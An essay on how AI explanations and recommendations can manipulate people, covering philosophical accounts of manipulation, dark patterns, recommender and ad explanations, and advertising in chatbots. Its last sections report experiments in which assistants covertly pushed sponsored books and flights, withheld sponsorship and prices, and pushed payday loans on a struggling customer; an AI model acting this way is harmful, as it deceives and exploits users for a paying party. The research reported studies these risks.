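Klenk agrees with Wang that transparency can be manipulative but rejects Wang's argument for this. People follow norms all the time, and if this were a weakness, most of social life would involve exploiting it. If the credit system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone disclosed how it works, and keeping it secret would hardly be better. Klenk argues that people who don't challenge the system because of the disclosure miss out on a benefit but aren't harmed by it. That seems doubtful if borrowers would otherwise have forced a reform, because the disclosure has then left them worse off, and many people would call that a harm. But Klenk is right that there is no evidence that this happens.

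On the indifference view, whether a disclosure is manipulative depends on its purpose. FICO might publish its criteria to help people work out how to get a high score, or to answer their questions about how the system decides. It could also publish the same text just to make them believe that the score is good, which would be manipulative.

Who receives the information also matters. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency" towards the people the system evaluates. Wang's argument about norms applies only to the second kind, because inspectors who read the training data aren't trying to improve their own scores. Inspectors can also check more than a borrower can, so they should be harder to soothe.

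The exchange continued with Franke's *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), which connects the critics of transparency with what Isaiah Berlin called positive liberty, or living as one's "higher self" would choose. Berlin warned that rulers can abuse this idea by claiming to know people's higher selves better than the people themselves do. In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, Klenk (2024) replies that the indifference view requires only that people who influence others try to show them the relevant reasons, not that anyone believe or want particular things.

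Klenk also concedes that a manipulative explanation may still inform users well and may be permissible. For example, a company manipulates its users if it explains a credit rating to satisfy the law and win their trust, without trying to show why the system deserves it. Anyone who wants to ban such an explanation needs an argument beyond the fact that it is manipulative.

### Explanations in conversation

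Customers increasingly get explanations from systems they can question. In *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, Alpsancar and Klenk (2026) discuss such "social" explainable AI, which adapts its explanations to the user. They warn that interacting with a system that seems human can make it look more trustworthy, whether or not its explanations are any good. Users with a "healthy distrust" can press the system until they get an explanation relevant to them, but this takes a lot of skill. Alpsancar and Klenk note that it also fits badly with the promise that AI will save people effort.

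Unlike a letter, a chatbot would let a refused applicant ask what else would have changed the decision. That would help her find reasons the bank had chosen not to give, provided the chatbot bases its answers on the model and doesn't invent them. But if the chatbot keeps offering reasons until she stops asking, this too selects for the reason that satisfies her, much as if the bank had shown her the most satisfying of five.

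### Deceptive design and unintended harm

Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that deliberately trick people into acting against their interests. In 2019 Michael Chromik and colleagues described how such patterns can occur in explanations that give users a false sense of security, leading them to trust a system too much. Gilpin and colleagues describe systems becoming "trusted without being trustworthy" as a new dark pattern, and add that marketing can mislead whole organisations this way, as well as individuals. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) suggests that companies could combine explanations with psychological data about their users to encourage unwarranted trust. It also warns that unscrupulous providers could exploit people's assumption that a model will stay the same. An applicant who raises her income to £45,000 on the bank's advice may find that the bank has since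 replaced the model.

Explanations can have the same effects without any such plan. In *Explainability Pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2021) describe an experiment they ran with colleagues. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots behaved identically but gave different explanations. One robot displayed only numbers, its estimates of how good each possible move was. Nobody told the participants what the numbers meant or which moves they belonged to.

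Participants with a background in AI found the robot that showed numbers the hardest to understand but rated it as more intelligent. They associated mathematics with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later. The numbers wouldn't have helped much, because they didn't show why one move was better than another. Participants without a background in AI thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and hadn't expected either reaction. Participants were giving their impressions of robots in a video, not deciding whether to rely on one, but their reactions resemble the effects that dishonest designers aim for.

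Ehsan and Riedl call such unintended harms "explainability pitfalls". They don't think good intentions excuse designers, who should look for pitfalls by testing explanations on different kinds of people. Someone who learns about a pitfall can turn it into a dark pattern. Because the effect of unlabelled numbers is now known, a company that adds them to its product can hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

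The harm is harder to name when software chooses the explanation. Most philosophers think manipulation requires intention. Jongepier and Klenk quote Marcia Baron's example of an apology that sounds odd for this reason: "I didn't realize I was manipulating you". Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that no manipulative intention or attitude can be found behind much of what algorithms show people, and that critics should instead talk about threats to personal autonomy.

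The blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* applies the indifference view to software. YouTube's "watch next" feature selects videos to meet a goal, regardless of whether they give the viewer any reason to watch. Another post on the same blog, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, accordingly treats the algorithm itself as the manipulator and argues that companies should take precautions before releasing one. The same reasoning would apply to a language model that a company has trained to write whatever explanations people rate highly. Calling the model a manipulator sounds strange, but the word matters little, because the company chose to train on ratings and could have checked whether they rewarded convincing falsehoods.

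### Four test cases

The three accounts often agree about crude tricks, but they disagree about explanations that are objectionable in only one or two of three respects: the provider's motive, the truth of what it says and the effect on the recipient.

| Explanation | Does it bypass reason? | Is the influence hidden? | Is the provider indifferent to revealing reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but chosen because it calms complaints | Only in the broad sense | Yes, unless the bank discloses how it chose | Yes |
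| Empty, but given in good faith | Perhaps, if people accept it automatically | Yes, but nobody intends it | No |
| Simplified, and leads to a better decision | No | Hardly, if the bank says that it simplified | Depends on why the bank simplified |
| False, but produces warranted reliance | No | Partly | Yes, if the provider only wanted to convince |

A bank's model rejects an applicant it would have approved if she had earned £45,000 or lived in a different postcode. The bank's letter truthfully mentions income but leaves out the postcode, because the bank knows from experience that people complain less when it mentions income. She reasons sensibly from what the letter tells her, so the bank hasn't bypassed her reason in the narrow sense, but it has in the broad sense, because she might have complained of discrimination if she had known about the postcode.

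If manipulation is hidden influence, the bank could avoid manipulating by printing its rule for choosing explanations on the letter, but the letter would then lose most of its calming effect. On the indifference view, the bank would still be manipulative, though less successful, because it would still have chosen the explanation for the wrong reason.

The bank might reply that it had to choose some explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", subtle ways of steering people's choices, with the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, having to choose an explanation doesn't entitle the bank to choose one in order to keep the customer quiet.

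Suppose a small lender tells every rejected applicant that "our system assessed your overall profile and found that it did not meet our criteria", and sincerely believes that this helps them. Some applicants may accept this explanation as automatically as people accepted the empty reason at the photocopier. If so, their reasoning has gone wrong, and they don't know why they feel reassured. This would count as manipulation if manipulation depended only on what happens to the recipient.

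Klenk says that a failed attempt to reveal reasons isn't manipulative. This seems right about the lender's character, but it doesn't help the applicants, who learn less from this letter than the other bank's applicant learned from a true statement about her income. The lender may also become manipulative without changing the letter. If it tests the letter, finds that people learn nothing from it, and keeps it because satisfaction has gone up, it has become indifferent to whether the letter reveals reasons.

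Klenk also counts a company as indifferent if it picks a kind of explanation only because its developers' software library includes it. Such a company is probably better described as careless than manipulative. The indifference view makes carelessness hard to distinguish from manipulation, which is its main weakness here.

**A simplified explanation that helps.** Another bank fits a 40-question decision tree to its model and cuts it to ten questions, as in Herman's example. The short version shows an applicant that her card debt led the bank to refuse her a loan. She pays off the debt, applies again and gets the loan. The explanation is persuasive in Herman's sense, but it helped her reason. Telling her that the bank left out some details would address any worry about secrecy.

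On the indifference view, whether the bank manipulated the applicant depends on why it shortened the tree. If it wanted her to understand, it did nothing wrong. If it wanted the better reviews that short explanations get, it was manipulating her, even though she received the same ten questions and the same loan. Many people will find that hard to accept, but it makes more sense when one considers the next applicant, whose refusal depended on the 23rd question, which the short tree leaves out. A bank that wanted applicants to understand would notice the omission and write her a different explanation, while a bank that only wanted good reviews would have no reason to.

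False explanations can produce warranted reliance. For example, a company might sell hospitals a diagnostic program and a second program that writes reasons for each diagnosis. The second program has no access to how the first one works, so its reasons are made up. But both programs struggle with unusual patients, so the reasons tend to be fluent when the diagnosis is right and muddled when it is wrong. Doctors learn the outcomes over several months and start double-checking diagnoses that come with muddled reasons. Their reliance now varies with the diagnostic program's accuracy, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a system that highlights punctuation when it makes mistakes. If a single false explanation happened to make a doctor follow good advice, her reliance wouldn't be warranted, because she would have followed bad advice just as readily.

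The doctors are reasoning well from a real pattern, so nothing has bypassed their reason. The company has hidden that the reasons are invented, but the doctors could go on using the pattern if they found out. For Klenk, the company is manipulative if it wanted only to convince, even if things turned out well. He compares this with a deceiver who accidentally makes people believe the truth. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, another paper by Klenk, describes an influential rival view on which manipulators try to make people violate what the manipulators themselves take to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. On that view, the company would also be manipulative if it knew the reasons were false and wanted doctors to believe them.

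The hospital could still read the texts as a warning signal, while telling the doctors that the texts don't explain anything and checking that the pattern still holds whenever the company updates either program.

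## Explainability as a selling point and explanations that promote products

Companies make money from explanations in several ways. A software vendor can advertise its product as explainable, and an online shop can attach a reason to each item it recommends. A social network can tell people why they are seeing an advertisement, which may make them more comfortable with targeted advertising. In each case, the company benefits if the explanation leaves people willing to buy or keep scrolling.

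### "Explainable" as a claim about a product

IBM's *What is explainable AI?* (2023, updated February 2026) defines explainable AI as methods that allow people "to comprehend and trust" the output of machine learning. Taken literally, this definition excludes methods that help people see that a system doesn't deserve trust. IBM tells business customers that explainability will help them rapidly "bring [their] AI models to production" and reduce their legal, compliance and reputational risks. It adds that many people don't trust AI but "need to learn to do it" to work with it efficiently. IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI* advertises governance tools that can raise employees' confidence, speed up adoption and improve customer trust.

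IBM also warns companies not to trust AI blindly and recommends that they keep monitoring their models. But it mistakenly describes LIME as the most popular technique for determining how accurate a model's predictions are. LIME imitates a model in the same way whether the model is right or wrong. A buyer who believed IBM's description could mistake a LIME chart for an accuracy test.

Opinion writers in the technology press make similar promises. Hall (2026), in *Why transparent AI matters for enterprise trust*, warns that "Black box AI risks slowing adoption", and Philogène (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, ask why*, argues that businesses need AI with traceable, explainable reasoning. Buyers, unlike vendors, are harmed by slow adoption only if the product is good.

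*Finance Leaders Demand AI Transparency as 71% Reject Unexplained Decisions* (2026), a press release from the accounting software company Sage, reports a survey of 2,275 senior finance staff by the market research firm IDC. In the survey, 71% said they would reject an AI tool that was 99% accurate if it couldn't explain its answers, 54% said their organisations would pay more for AI that showed how it reached its outputs, and 71% said that adopting "Glass Box" design would greatly improve a vendor's standing with them. Sage sponsored IDC's white paper, and CFOtech Australia reports that Sage describes its own products as "glass box".

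The respondents may not have meant it so strongly. Insightful Accountant's *Sage releases IDC whitepaper* reports that only 44% called glass-box transparency non-negotiable for deploying AI. Anyone who would really reject a 99%-accurate tool because it gave no explanation should have been in that 44%. The article also describes the rejected tool more narrowly, as one that couldn't produce a "human-readable reasoning trace". A language model can produce a readable trace for almost any answer, so a vendor could meet this demand without telling buyers much.

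Rejecting the more accurate tool could also be expensive. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices and can choose between an unexplained tool that gets 99% right and an explained one that gets 95% right. The first makes 10 mistakes and the second makes 50, so staff would have to catch 40 of the 50 to match the first tool. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions, the group with the best explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. Still, finance leaders have reasons to insist on explanations, since they must defend their accounts to auditors and may not believe a vendor's claim of 99% accuracy.

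Sage's survey also found that finance staff spend nearly 13 hours a week checking and defending AI outputs. Aaron Harris, Sage's chief technology officer, says they don't have hours to spend "playing detective". Explanations could save some of that time by making checks quicker, or by making people feel that they needn't check. Either would look like a success in a survey about time saved, but the second would let more mistakes into the accounts.

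### What a buyer could check

Sage's documentation promises that users of *Sage Copilot*, an assistant that answers questions about a company's accounts, will understand "the 'why' behind every answer with clear, transparent reasoning." According to CFOtech Australia, Sage's approach is to show calculations, data sources and intermediate steps in a form that people can audit.

A buyer can test much of this. She could ask how much the company owes its suppliers, open the bills the assistant cites, and add them up. She could change one bill in a test copy of the accounts and ask again, to see whether the answer and the reasoning both change. She could also enter a bill twice to see whether the reasoning makes the duplicate easy to spot. These tests would not show why the model chose those bills, but an accountant mostly needs to know whether the total is right.

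She could test separately whether the explanations help her staff. Davis and colleagues recommend giving everyone the same task but randomly withholding the explanation from some people. If both groups do equally well, the explanation hasn't proved useful. They also suggest measuring how well people and the AI each do alone, because a company might do best to automate the task entirely.

They cite an encouraging example in which people identified a tree's species from a picture of a leaf. When people saw only the model's answers, they did about as well as the model, which suggests that they were mostly agreeing with it. They did better than the model when they also saw explanations.

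*Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans. The surgeons were right 83% of the time on their own and 88% with the AI's predictions, the same as the AI alone. Adding coloured maps of the regions that had influenced the AI made no further difference, and one surgeon complained that the maps "were just pretty, but they didn't explain anything".

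A small company can't easily run experiments like these, and Sage's survey covered companies with as few as 20 employees. The vendor could run the experiments instead and publish the results, including how many of the product's mistakes users caught.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language in place of ethical conduct. Jin and colleagues argue that people can be suspected of it if they claim that a technique makes AI explainable without testing whether it does. They compare this to claiming that a model makes accurate predictions without measuring its accuracy.

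By that standard, a lot of research is suspect. Jin and colleagues cite a review of 312 papers proposing explanation techniques at leading AI conferences. A third of them included neither quantitative tests nor a user study. Researchers who did evaluate their techniques most often measured plausibility, which 62 of 181 papers used.

Jin and colleagues had used plausibility themselves. They saw the problem when a neurosurgeon told them he was satisfied with an explanation and could trust the AI's prediction, even though the prediction was wrong. They now compare the practice to paying auditors for every favourable report. An explanation, like an audit, is supposed to reveal faults, and it can't do that if it is always reassuring.

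People who build AI seem to know that explainability tools are weak. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, based on surveys and interviews with 59 builders who had experience of transparency, found little confidence in existing explainability tools and few incentives to be transparent. Jin and colleagues also cite interviews with 12 practitioners working on AI for social good, many of whom said they used explanation methods mainly to help get their papers published.

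Calling every untested claim ethics washing would be unfair, because a vendor may sincerely believe that its explanations work, or be right without having checked. The accusation is fairer when the company has evidence that its explanations mislead people, or avoids looking for it. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* describes research showing that a model can look fair in the output of explanation tools while still making biased decisions. A company that knows this and still presents such output as proof of fairness has little excuse.

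Outsiders usually can't tell which kind of company they are dealing with. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) raises the same problem about AI companies' ethics offices, which may be merely symbolic.

Regulators have punished some unsupported claims about AI. Allan reports in *What is AI washing?* that the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, for misleading claims about how they used AI. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices American advertising, announced a case against IntelliVision, alleging that the company lacked evidence for its claim that its facial-recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. None of these cases concerned explainability, and regulators don't appear to have penalised anyone for an unsupported claim about it. Such a case would be harder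 to bring because "explainable" has no agreed meaning, and a vendor could point to almost any chart or paragraph as an explanation.

Buyers can't see that a system is sound just by looking at it, so a vendor with a good product needs some way to show it. Calling the product "explainable" tells buyers little, because a vendor with a bad product can say the same just as easily. An honest vendor does better with an offer that would be costly for a bad one to match, such as a trial on the buyer's own data or a refund if the product's error rate exceeds a stated limit.

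### Reasons attached to recommendations

Online shops and streaming services have explained their recommendations for longer than most companies have sold "explainable AI". In 2007 Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff surveyed this work and listed seven aims that an explanation might have:

- transparency, or showing how the system works
- scrutability, or letting users tell the system that it is wrong
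- trust, or increasing users' confidence in the system
- effectiveness, or helping users make good decisions
- persuasiveness, or convincing users to try or buy something
- efficiency, or helping users decide faster
- satisfaction, or making the system more pleasant to use

Persuasiveness is on the list as a legitimate aim, since a bookshop is entitled to try to sell books, but it can conflict with effectiveness. According to *Explaining recommendations* (Tintarev, 2009), an effective explanation helps people find items that they still like after trying them, and discard items that they wouldn't like. A persuasive explanation only has to get people to choose an item, whether or not they end up liking it.

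Satisfaction can also conflict with effectiveness. In four later studies, Tintarev and Masthoff tailored explanations of films and cameras to the features each person cared about. This made people worse at judging the items, not better as the researchers had expected, although people may have liked the explanations more.

The most influential early experiment measured persuasion. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues showed 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, 21 ways of explaining a recommendation. They hid the film's title and asked users to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to see it. The highest-scoring explanation was a simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film, grouped into good, neutral and bad ratings. It averaged 5.25, compared with about 4.5 for recommendations with no supporting information. A statement that MovieLens had predicted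 the user's ratings correctly 80% of the time came a close second.

Some explanations did worse than none, including a more complicated graph that also showed how similar each of the other viewers was to the user. This supports the argument companies often make for simple explanations, that a complete one is no use to customers who can't or won't read it.

But all 21 explanations drew on data from the same recommendation, so a higher score couldn't mean that the film was better. The experiment measured which designs sold the film best. Herlocker and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people choose films they would enjoy, but the results were inconclusive.

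### Promotion and satisfaction

In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney wrote that an explanation should help people make an informed judgement, and that its goal should not be "to 'sell' the user on the item". They called selling "promotion" and helping people find things they actually like "satisfaction", and devised a way to distinguish the two.

Their system recommended a book to a reader based on books she had already rated. It showed her an explanation of the recommendation, without the title or author, and she rated the book from 1 to 5 based on that explanation. She did this for each style of explanation, then examined the book and rated it again. Subtracting the second rating from the first shows how far the explanation misled her. A positive difference means the explanation oversold the book, and a negative difference means it undersold it.

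Here is an invented example with four books and three styles of explanation.

| Basis of the reader's rating | Book A | Book B | Book C | Book D | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the book | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Explanation style 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Explanation style 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation style 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Style 1 leads the reader to overestimate how she will rate the books by an average of one point. If she buys every book she expects to rate 4 or higher, she buys all four with style 1, including two she won't much like. With style 2, she buys only Book D. She avoids both disappointing books but also misses Book C, which she would have enjoyed. The shop sells three fewer books with style 2, so it would need a reason other than immediate revenue to prefer that style.

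The average gap isn't enough, because Style 3's errors cancel out even though it leads the reader to buy the two worst books and ignore the two best. Evaluators also need to check whether the books she rates higher from their explanations are the ones she rates higher later. This is similar to checking whether someone accepts right advice more often than wrong advice.

Bilgic and Mooney tested three styles of explanation for book recommendations on 34 people. The neighbour style showed a bar chart of ratings from readers with similar tastes, like the explanation that did best in Herlocker's study. The keyword style listed words from the book's description that matched the reader's preferences. The influence style listed the books the reader had previously rated that most affected the recommendation.

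The neighbour-style charts led people to overrate books by an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale, while the average gap for the other two styles was about zero. Ratings based on the charts also had practically no correlation with people's later ratings, compared with correlations of 0.34 for the keyword style and 0.23 for the past-ratings style. So the charts raised people's expectations without helping them tell good books from bad ones. Fatih Gedikli and colleagues, who later worked on keyword explanations, likewise say the neighbour style promotes items well but makes their real quality harder to judge.

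This is probably because a recommender usually picks books that similar readers liked, so their ratings look good for almost every book it recommends, including the ones this reader won't enjoy. The chart may accurately show why the system chose the book, but it does little to help her choose among recommended books. A reader who sees the keywords "dragons" and "prophecy" learns something about the book itself, and can skip it if she is tired of reading about dragons.

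Even the better styles were far from accurate, since a correlation of 0.34 means that ratings based on keywords accounted for only about 12% of the variation in later ratings. People also gave their second ratings after looking at the books' Amazon pages, not after reading the books. Those pages contain publishers' descriptions as well as reviews, so the second ratings may have been too generous as well. If so, the charts led people to overrate the books by even more than 0.74 points.

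Overselling also matters more for a camera, where a disappointed buyer may lose several hundred pounds, than for a film that wastes an evening. Shops can limit the harm by accepting returns, which gives them a reason to care about people's second ratings.

Some designers have built promotion into the content of explanations. Cataldo Musto and colleagues generated explanations from characteristics that reviewers often mentioned "with a positive sentiment, of course". If reviewers praise a camera's lens and complain about its battery, such an explanation will mention only the lens. This information may be true, and the shopper may want it. But every camera has some good feature, so someone comparing two cameras also needs to know about weaknesses such as a poor battery.

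### Why am I seeing this ad?

Advertising platforms such as Facebook explain to a user how they chose her to see an advertisement for running shoes, not why the shoes are good. The explanation can still serve the company by making targeted advertising seem less intrusive.

In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested the explanations Facebook gave when users clicked "Why am I seeing this?". They recruited a few dozen volunteers, who installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanation of each. The researchers then bought advertisements and aimed them at these volunteers. Because they had set the targeting criteria, they knew what a complete explanation would contain.

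They found Facebook's explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic facts such as age and location, Facebook named at most one of an advertiser's criteria. Some explanations suggested criteria the researchers had never set. When an advertiser had used several criteria of the same kind, Facebook seemed to name the one that applied to the most people.

That is nearly the worst choice for someone who wants to know why she was targeted. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach people interested in both cooking and debt relief. Half of all users are interested in cooking and 1% in debt relief, and the two interests are unrelated. Facebook tells her that the advertiser wanted people interested in cooking. Only 1% of those people are in the target audience, compared with 50% of people interested in debt relief. The explanation is true, but it leaves out what she would most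 want to know, that Facebook thinks she is in debt.

Andreou and colleagues pointed out that an advertiser could hide a sensitive targeting criterion by adding another that nearly everyone meets, because Facebook would name that one in its explanation instead.

Facebook could fairly argue that the explanation should be short, because a list of twenty criteria would be unreadable and few people press the button anyway. Advertisers may also not want competitors to learn their methods. But naming the rarest criterion would have taken no more space than naming the most common one.

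Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required all but the smallest online platforms to identify each advertisement and who is behind it, and to give "meaningful information" about the "main parameters" that determined who sees it. Platforms must also tell people how to change those parameters, where possible. The Act bans advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation. It doesn't specify how many parameters count as "main", so platforms still have some choice about what to mention, although it would be hard to argue that cooking was the main parameter in the example.

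Facebook's explanations have also changed. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, added summaries of how people's activity, such as liking a post or visiting a sports website, may inform the machine-learning models that choose their ads. A list of the advertiser's criteria leaves out the role of these models. In 2019 Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. Facebook showed the lumber ads to an audience that was about 90% men and the supermarket cashier ads to one that was about 85% women. Even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria wouldn't have mentioned sex, and someone who never saw the lumber ads had no ad to ask about.

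Comparing many advertisements can reveal a pattern like that, which no explanation given to one person can show. The Digital Services Act therefore also requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of their advertisements, including the main parameters that advertisers used to target or exclude groups of people. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its archive lacked basic information such as each advertisement's topic and who paid for it.

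## AI assistants that are paid to recommend

Facebook shows advertisements, and its explanations of them, separately from the content the user came to read. A conversational assistant can combine all three in one answer. When someone asks which running shoes to buy, the same system picks the shoes, describes the alternatives and explains its choice. If a shoe company pays the assistant's owner, the payment can affect the explanation as well as the pick, and the shopper may have nothing to compare them with.

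A shopper can raise doubts, and the assistant can answer them one by one, as a salesperson would. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a review of 121 randomised trials which found that AI models were as good as people at shifting attitudes and behaviour. Few shops can afford a skilled salesperson for every visitor, but an AI assistant costs very little.

### Advertising in assistants today

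In May 2025, Google extended advertising to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and by December it had added eleven more countries, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues' *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Qiu and Mei's *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites Google's statement that these advertisements can appear above or below a summary and, in some countries, inside it. The paper also describes Microsoft's Copilot, which puts advertisements below its answer and introduces each one with an "ad voice" that explains how it relates to the conversation.

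OpenAI announced its plans for advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence", meaning that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. OpenAI began testing advertisements on 9 February with American adults on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says advertisements are matched to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her reactions to earlier advertisements. Advertisers can't read her chats, and no advertisements may appear near topics such as health or politics.

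The business grew quickly. By the end of August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business covered 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, and that over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether the answers are independent of the advertising. OpenAI says in its help pages that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a language model that interprets the conversation, runs the auctions and places the advertisements. Both can be true, since the model that selects advertisements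 needn't be the one that writes answers. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, know of only one audit of advertisements in a working chatbot. It found that ChatGPT shows them below its answers and apart from the text. An answer could still favour an advertiser even with this layout.

In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and called the early results encouraging. If advertisers don't influence the answers, people are right to trust them as much as before. But users who can't tell whether advertisers influence an answer would probably report the same trust either way, so the result is weak evidence that their trust is warranted.

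### Books that someone had secretly sponsored

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen if an assistant argued for sponsored products. They recruited 2,012 American e-book readers, who each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

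One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups chatted with an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one chat group, the assistant displayed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three chat groups, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They warned one of these three groups about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books. For another, they told the assistant to hide its intent.

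| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
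| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Switching from search to chat made no significant difference to how often people chose sponsored books, but persuasion by the assistant more than doubled the rate. The assistant's arguments led about 34 in every 100 people to choose a sponsored book when they would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

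The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named books that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the group that faced persuasion without labels, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction. This seems too strong, because more than 60% of every group had preferred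 a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

The assistants rarely lied, and fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common, and appeals to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. For the other books, the assistants added more caveats and warnings, or wrote brief, flat descriptions. This neglect of the alternatives was a better predictor than praise of whether people chose a sponsored book. The link may not be causal, because the assistants chose their own tactics in each conversation.

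The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the extra praise was no evidence that a book suited the reader. A reader who took a warm, detailed description as a sign of a good match was mostly responding to sponsorship.

The researchers told the assistants to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show that assistants promote sponsors without such instructions. It also doesn't show that people ended up with bad books. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, although some readers may have passed up a book they would have enjoyed more. But a company that pays for promotion might have a worse or more expensive product than its rivals.

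### A gentle hint from the operator

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used a more expensive product and a weaker instruction. They set up 23 models as assistants on a travel-booking site. The system prompt, which contains the site's instructions to the model and is hidden from the customer, suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the site a commission, but left the decision to the model. The customer asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a similar sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

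Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models recommended it 64% of the time to customers whose messages suggested they were well off, and 49% of the time to poorer customers. A rich traveller gains nothing by paying double for a similar flight, even if a few hundred dollars matter less to her.

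In another test, the customer asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the price 21% of the time. A customer could therefore be given only true reasons and still not learn the fact that would have made her more cautious.

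Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it nearly always left out the sponsorship. So a customer can't tell from fair-sounding reasons whether anyone has paid.

The worst results came when a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt encouraged the models to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, while the other nine models in this test did so at least 60% of the time.

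Instructions from the site can also help the customer. When Wu and colleagues told the models to consider only the customer's interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, whichever side the instruction favoured. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. OpenAI says it runs advertisements in ChatGPT differently, without a hint in the system prompt. But any business that builds an assistant on one of these models can write such a hint, and its customers won't see it.

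### Asking for a comparison table

Customers' instructions can also change what an assistant recommends. In May 2026, Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten models that anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the customer also asked for a neutral comparison table of every flight, the rate fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

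The title of their paper, *Just Ask for a Table*, overstates the table's role. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone reduced the rate to 2.4% for the ten models and 6.5% for the other two. The researchers didn't test the table alone. The instruction also works only because the flights differed in little except price. Someone buying headphones or choosing a pension can't state what they want so simply.

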